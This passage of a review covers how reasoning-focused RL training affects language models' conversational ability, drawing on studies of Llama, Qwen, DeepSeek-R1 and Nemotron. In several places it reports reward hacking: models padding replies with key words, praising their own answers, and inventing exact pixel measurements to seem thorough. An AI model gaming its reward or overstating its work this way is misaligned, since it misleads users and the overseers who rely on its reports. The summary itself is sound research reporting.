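The mixed copy was almost as good as each specialist at its own subject, even though it was trained on no more prompts in total. This remedy needs an example answer for every request and rewards resemblance to that example, so a good letter that took another approach could score badly. The scoring also has to take word order into account. When Jiang and colleagues ignored it, the model wrote very long replies to fit in more key words.

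### Mathematics training on models that already converse

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues repeated some of the training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Training on mathematics with a checker raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. Mathematics training again helped less than chat training, but it did not lower either score.

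This is useful evidence because the model could already hold a conversation. But its MATH500 score rose only from 43.6 to 46.8, so the training may have been too mild to harm its conversational ability.

One chat score did fall in a different experiment, in which Yin and colleagues took the Qwen copy that had finished chat training and trained it on mathematics. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score stayed at about 80. When they trained the same copy on web questions instead, its AlpacaEval score hardly changed (60.4).

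When trained on mathematics before chat, the model scored 83.2 on MATH500, 80.3 on Arena-Hard and 48.8 on AlpacaEval. It did better on MATH500 and worse on AlpacaEval than the copy trained on chat first, which doesn't fit neatly with Yin and colleagues' conclusion that the order decides which gain survives. Both copies still did much better at conversation than the copy trained only on mathematics, but they needed a second full round of training.

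### Whether the judges share the reward model's tastes

The reward model might give higher scores for the same superficial features as the LLM judges do, in which case the chat-trained copy would have learned to write replies that score well with judges rather than replies people prefer. The chat-trained copy wrote longer replies, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval, compared with about 440 for the copies trained with a checker. But when Arena-Hard scores were corrected for length and formatting, the chat-trained copy still scored 77.0 and the mathematics-trained one 62.8, a gap only one point smaller than before the correction.

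The choice of judge made a bigger difference. Yin and colleagues first used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, then judged three of the copies again with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained copy's lead over the mathematics-trained copy fell from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The chat-trained copy therefore led under both judges, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the judge. The two judges and the reward model could still share biases that people don't have, and no people rated the replies.

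The copies also never learned to reason at length. Their answers to MATH500 problems had a median length of roughly 430 to 560 tokens, about the same as the base model's, and the tests had thinking turned off. The study therefore provides good evidence about rewarding correct answers but little about long chains of thought.

### Long reasoning before ordinary replies

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, rewarded the chat replies of models that write a chain of thought first. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.1-8B the format, then trained copies with RL on chat, mathematics or an equal mixture of the two. A reward model scored the chat replies. The WildBench scores in the table cover 1,024 real requests and range from −100 to 100, where 0 means the reply is about as good as GPT-4's.

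| RL training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Equal mixture | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Training on mathematics barely changed conversational performance. Training on the mixture kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and most of the gain on WildBench, but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval. All the runs had the same number of training steps, so the model trained on the mixture again had less chat training.

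The reasoning itself seems to have helped. Across several models, copies that reasoned before replying usually beat matched copies that didn't by three to seven points on chat tests. Stopping the reasoning before 128 tokens lowered the Llama copy's average chat score from 35.4 to 27.2, and prompting it to continue past 512 raised the average to 37.5. The benefit depended on training. Telling the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think first, without training it to do so, cut its AlpacaEval score from 42.0 to 21.8.

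Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a small blind comparison in which human evaluators preferred the reasoning copy's reply to its matched partner's for 31 of 50 requests. This result agrees with the LLM judges, but it could be due to chance.

The chat training made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse at following checkable instructions, a kind of decline people usually blame on mathematics training. Its score on IFEval, which tests such instructions, fell from 75.6 to 57.1 over the whole procedure. Reasoning can't be the main cause, since the matched copy trained without it fell to 61.2. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether a reply has obeyed a rule such as a ban on commas. A developer who wants both warm replies and obedience to such rules would probably have to add a program that checks whether replies follow the rules.

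Another drawback is that models learn to exploit the reward model. During RL, the share of replies that praised themselves rose by 22 percentage points in the Llama copy that reasoned and by 11 points in the matched copy that didn't. Bhaskar and colleagues also added a bonus for using the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of the reasoning copy's replies and 19% of the other copy's, though both were at about 95% by step 100.

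Restoring a model's chat ability after heavy reasoning training may be harder than training both skills from the start. After the same chat training, the reasoning model OpenThinker2-7B averaged 40.5 on four chat and writing tests, up from 37.4, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.3. But OpenThinker2-7B scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, so it didn't trail on every test.

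### A steep loss when nobody rewards open-ended replies

The largest decline in these studies comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model that can process images, on about 500,000 questions with definite answers. The questions covered charts, science, spatial reasoning, general knowledge and finding objects. They then measured the model's average score on three tests of open-ended replies and instruction following.

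| Training | Open-ended score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8 |
| Questions with definite answers, simple answer tags | 26.8 |
| The same questions, with better instructions and a separate box for short answers | 47.7 |
| Open-ended requests added and rewarded | 70.6 |

With simple tags, the model began to answer everything tersely, even requests for a full description. Better instructions and a different answer format recovered more than half of the loss, so the way the researchers asked for answers caused much of it. They eliminated the rest only by adding 100,000 open-ended tasks. A language model judged the descriptions, and programs checked whether the answers followed instructions such as length limits.

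Adding the prompts didn't work without a suitable reward. When Sarch and colleagues trained on all the tasks but used a standard mathematics checker as the reward for every task, the open-ended score was 34.3. This supports Yin and colleagues' finding that both the prompts and the reward matter.

Training only on conversation also did harm. A copy trained only on open-ended tasks got worse in every other category, by 2.1 to 7.7 points. A copy trained on the same number of examples, 100,000, spread over all six categories improved in every one. So the harm seems to come more from training on a narrow range of tasks than from reasoning tasks in particular.

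The recovery to 70.6 is probably somewhat inflated. The judge that supplied rewards in training belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges in the evaluation. The reward also used instruction checks from MMIFEval, one of the three tests. The finished model's score rose by 13.0 points on MMIFEval and by 3.7 and 5.4 on the other two. Even without MMIFEval, though, the finished model shows no sign of a remaining loss.

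The model scored slightly lower on science and mathematics questions after training on the broad dataset (45.3) than after training on the best narrow one (47.0). Training with the judge also led to new bad habits in early runs. The model declared that its own response "fully satisfies the prompt" and invented exact pixel measurements that made its answers seem thorough. Sarch and colleagues stopped this by instructing the judge to give the lowest score to any reply containing self-praise.

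### How DeepSeek repaired R1

Large developers have faced the same problems. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained almost entirely by rewarding correct answers. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. It was also limited at writing and answering general questions.

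To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples with a more conversational way of thinking. It then ran RL on reasoning problems with an extra reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the intended language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek combined the reward for correctness with a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. A chain of 1,000 words with 150 in the wrong language would receive 0.85 for language. DeepSeek found that this addition made the reasoning slightly worse but easier for people to read. This is a small trade-off of the kind the inherent view predicts, though it concerns the language of the reasoning and not the quality of the final reply.

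Another round of supervised fine-tuning followed, on reasoning and other material, including writing. The last stage was RL on a mixture of tasks. Programs checked the answers to reasoning problems, while reward models scored general replies for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model scored only the part of each reply meant for the user, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning.

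DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them. R1-Zero had trained with answer checkers for 10,400 steps. Developers therefore have a practical reason to put more effort into reasoning, because a checker remains useful for much longer than an imperfect reward model. Until reward models improve, conversation may keep lagging behind reasoning, even at a company that cares about it.

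### What Qwen3's last stages cost

According to Lambert, Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B follow recipes much like R1's. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages. The first uses supervised fine-tuning to teach long reasoning on mathematics, code, logic and science. It leaves out requests for general writing because their answers are hard to check. The second stage uses RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. This raised the largest model's score on a mathematics competition from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps.

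In the third stage, Alibaba trained the model to answer with thinking on or off. The thinking examples were answers the model had written itself, which was meant to preserve its reasoning ability. The examples without thinking included creative writing, role-play and instruction following. The fourth stage was RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following.

After the last two stages of training, the model's scores in thinking mode fell on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Alibaba accepted the decline in return for a more versatile model. This is probably the best evidence for a trade-off in a full commercial training recipe, because it comes from strong reasoning models rather than small ones that were still making easy gains.

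Alibaba's result doesn't show that the trade-off was unavoidable, because the broader training came after the reasoning training, and almost any later training can disturb an earlier skill. Alibaba might have lost less by mixing the stages or adding more hard problems to the last stage. In Yin and colleagues' study, chat training after mathematics caused no loss in mathematics, but the level of skill was far lower.

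### Separate models for thinking and for quick answers

Another remedy is to stop asking one set of weights to do everything. Alibaba later released separate Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) includes results for a model with 30 billion parameters, where the original could switch between modes:

| Setting | Original, mathematics | Separate model, mathematics | Original, code | Separate model, code |
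|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 21.6 | 61.3 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| With thinking | 70.9 | 85.0 | 57.4 | 66.0 |

Each specialist did much better than the original in its own setting. But they were newer, so better data or more training could account for much of the gain. The scores also measure only reasoning. The Instruct version, the model for quick answers, scored 61.3, so Alibaba didn't keep reasoning out of it.

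The thinking version of a model is not necessarily worse at handling open-ended requests. In Sarch and colleagues' tests of replies about images, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 81.4 and the Instruct version averaged 78.2.

Separate models cost more to train, test and run, and someone has to choose between them. A user may also need both in one conversation. The bereaved daughter might ask for help with the letter and then want to divide the funeral bill among four relatives who have already paid different amounts. If the service moves her to another model for the arithmetic, the tone may change partway through.

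### Replaying old examples

When developers add a skill to a finished model, they can mix examples of what it could already do into the training data, a technique called replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes using replay while teaching Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super to operate a computer terminal and to handle Welsh and British customs.

About 22% of the examples came from Nemotron's original training data or from answers the unmodified model wrote. Some included reasoning and some didn't, so that the model would keep both modes. After supervised fine-tuning, its score on the terminal test rose from 43.6 to 52.7. With reasoning on, its IFEval score stayed at 90.2, its IFBench score rose from 69.7 to 73.8, and its school mathematics score rose from 93.6 to 94.0.

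A large model can therefore learn new technical work by imitation without losing its ability to follow instructions. But Drayson didn't train a 120-billion-parameter copy without replay, so replay may not be the only reason the ability survived. The training method, which changes only a small set of added weights, may also have helped. None of the tests measured warmth or the quality of a conversation.

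Trials on a related model with four billion parameters did compare training with and without replay:

| Training | IFEval | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| New material without replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| New material with replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replay restored most of the lost instruction-following ability but none of the lost mathematical ability. The replayed answers came from chat and instruction-following prompts, which may explain why they protected only that skill. Drayson also changed other training settings between runs, so the effect of replay is uncertain. Replay uses part of the training budget, and a developer has to know which skills need protecting. It also can't teach a model to converse better than it did in the replayed answers.
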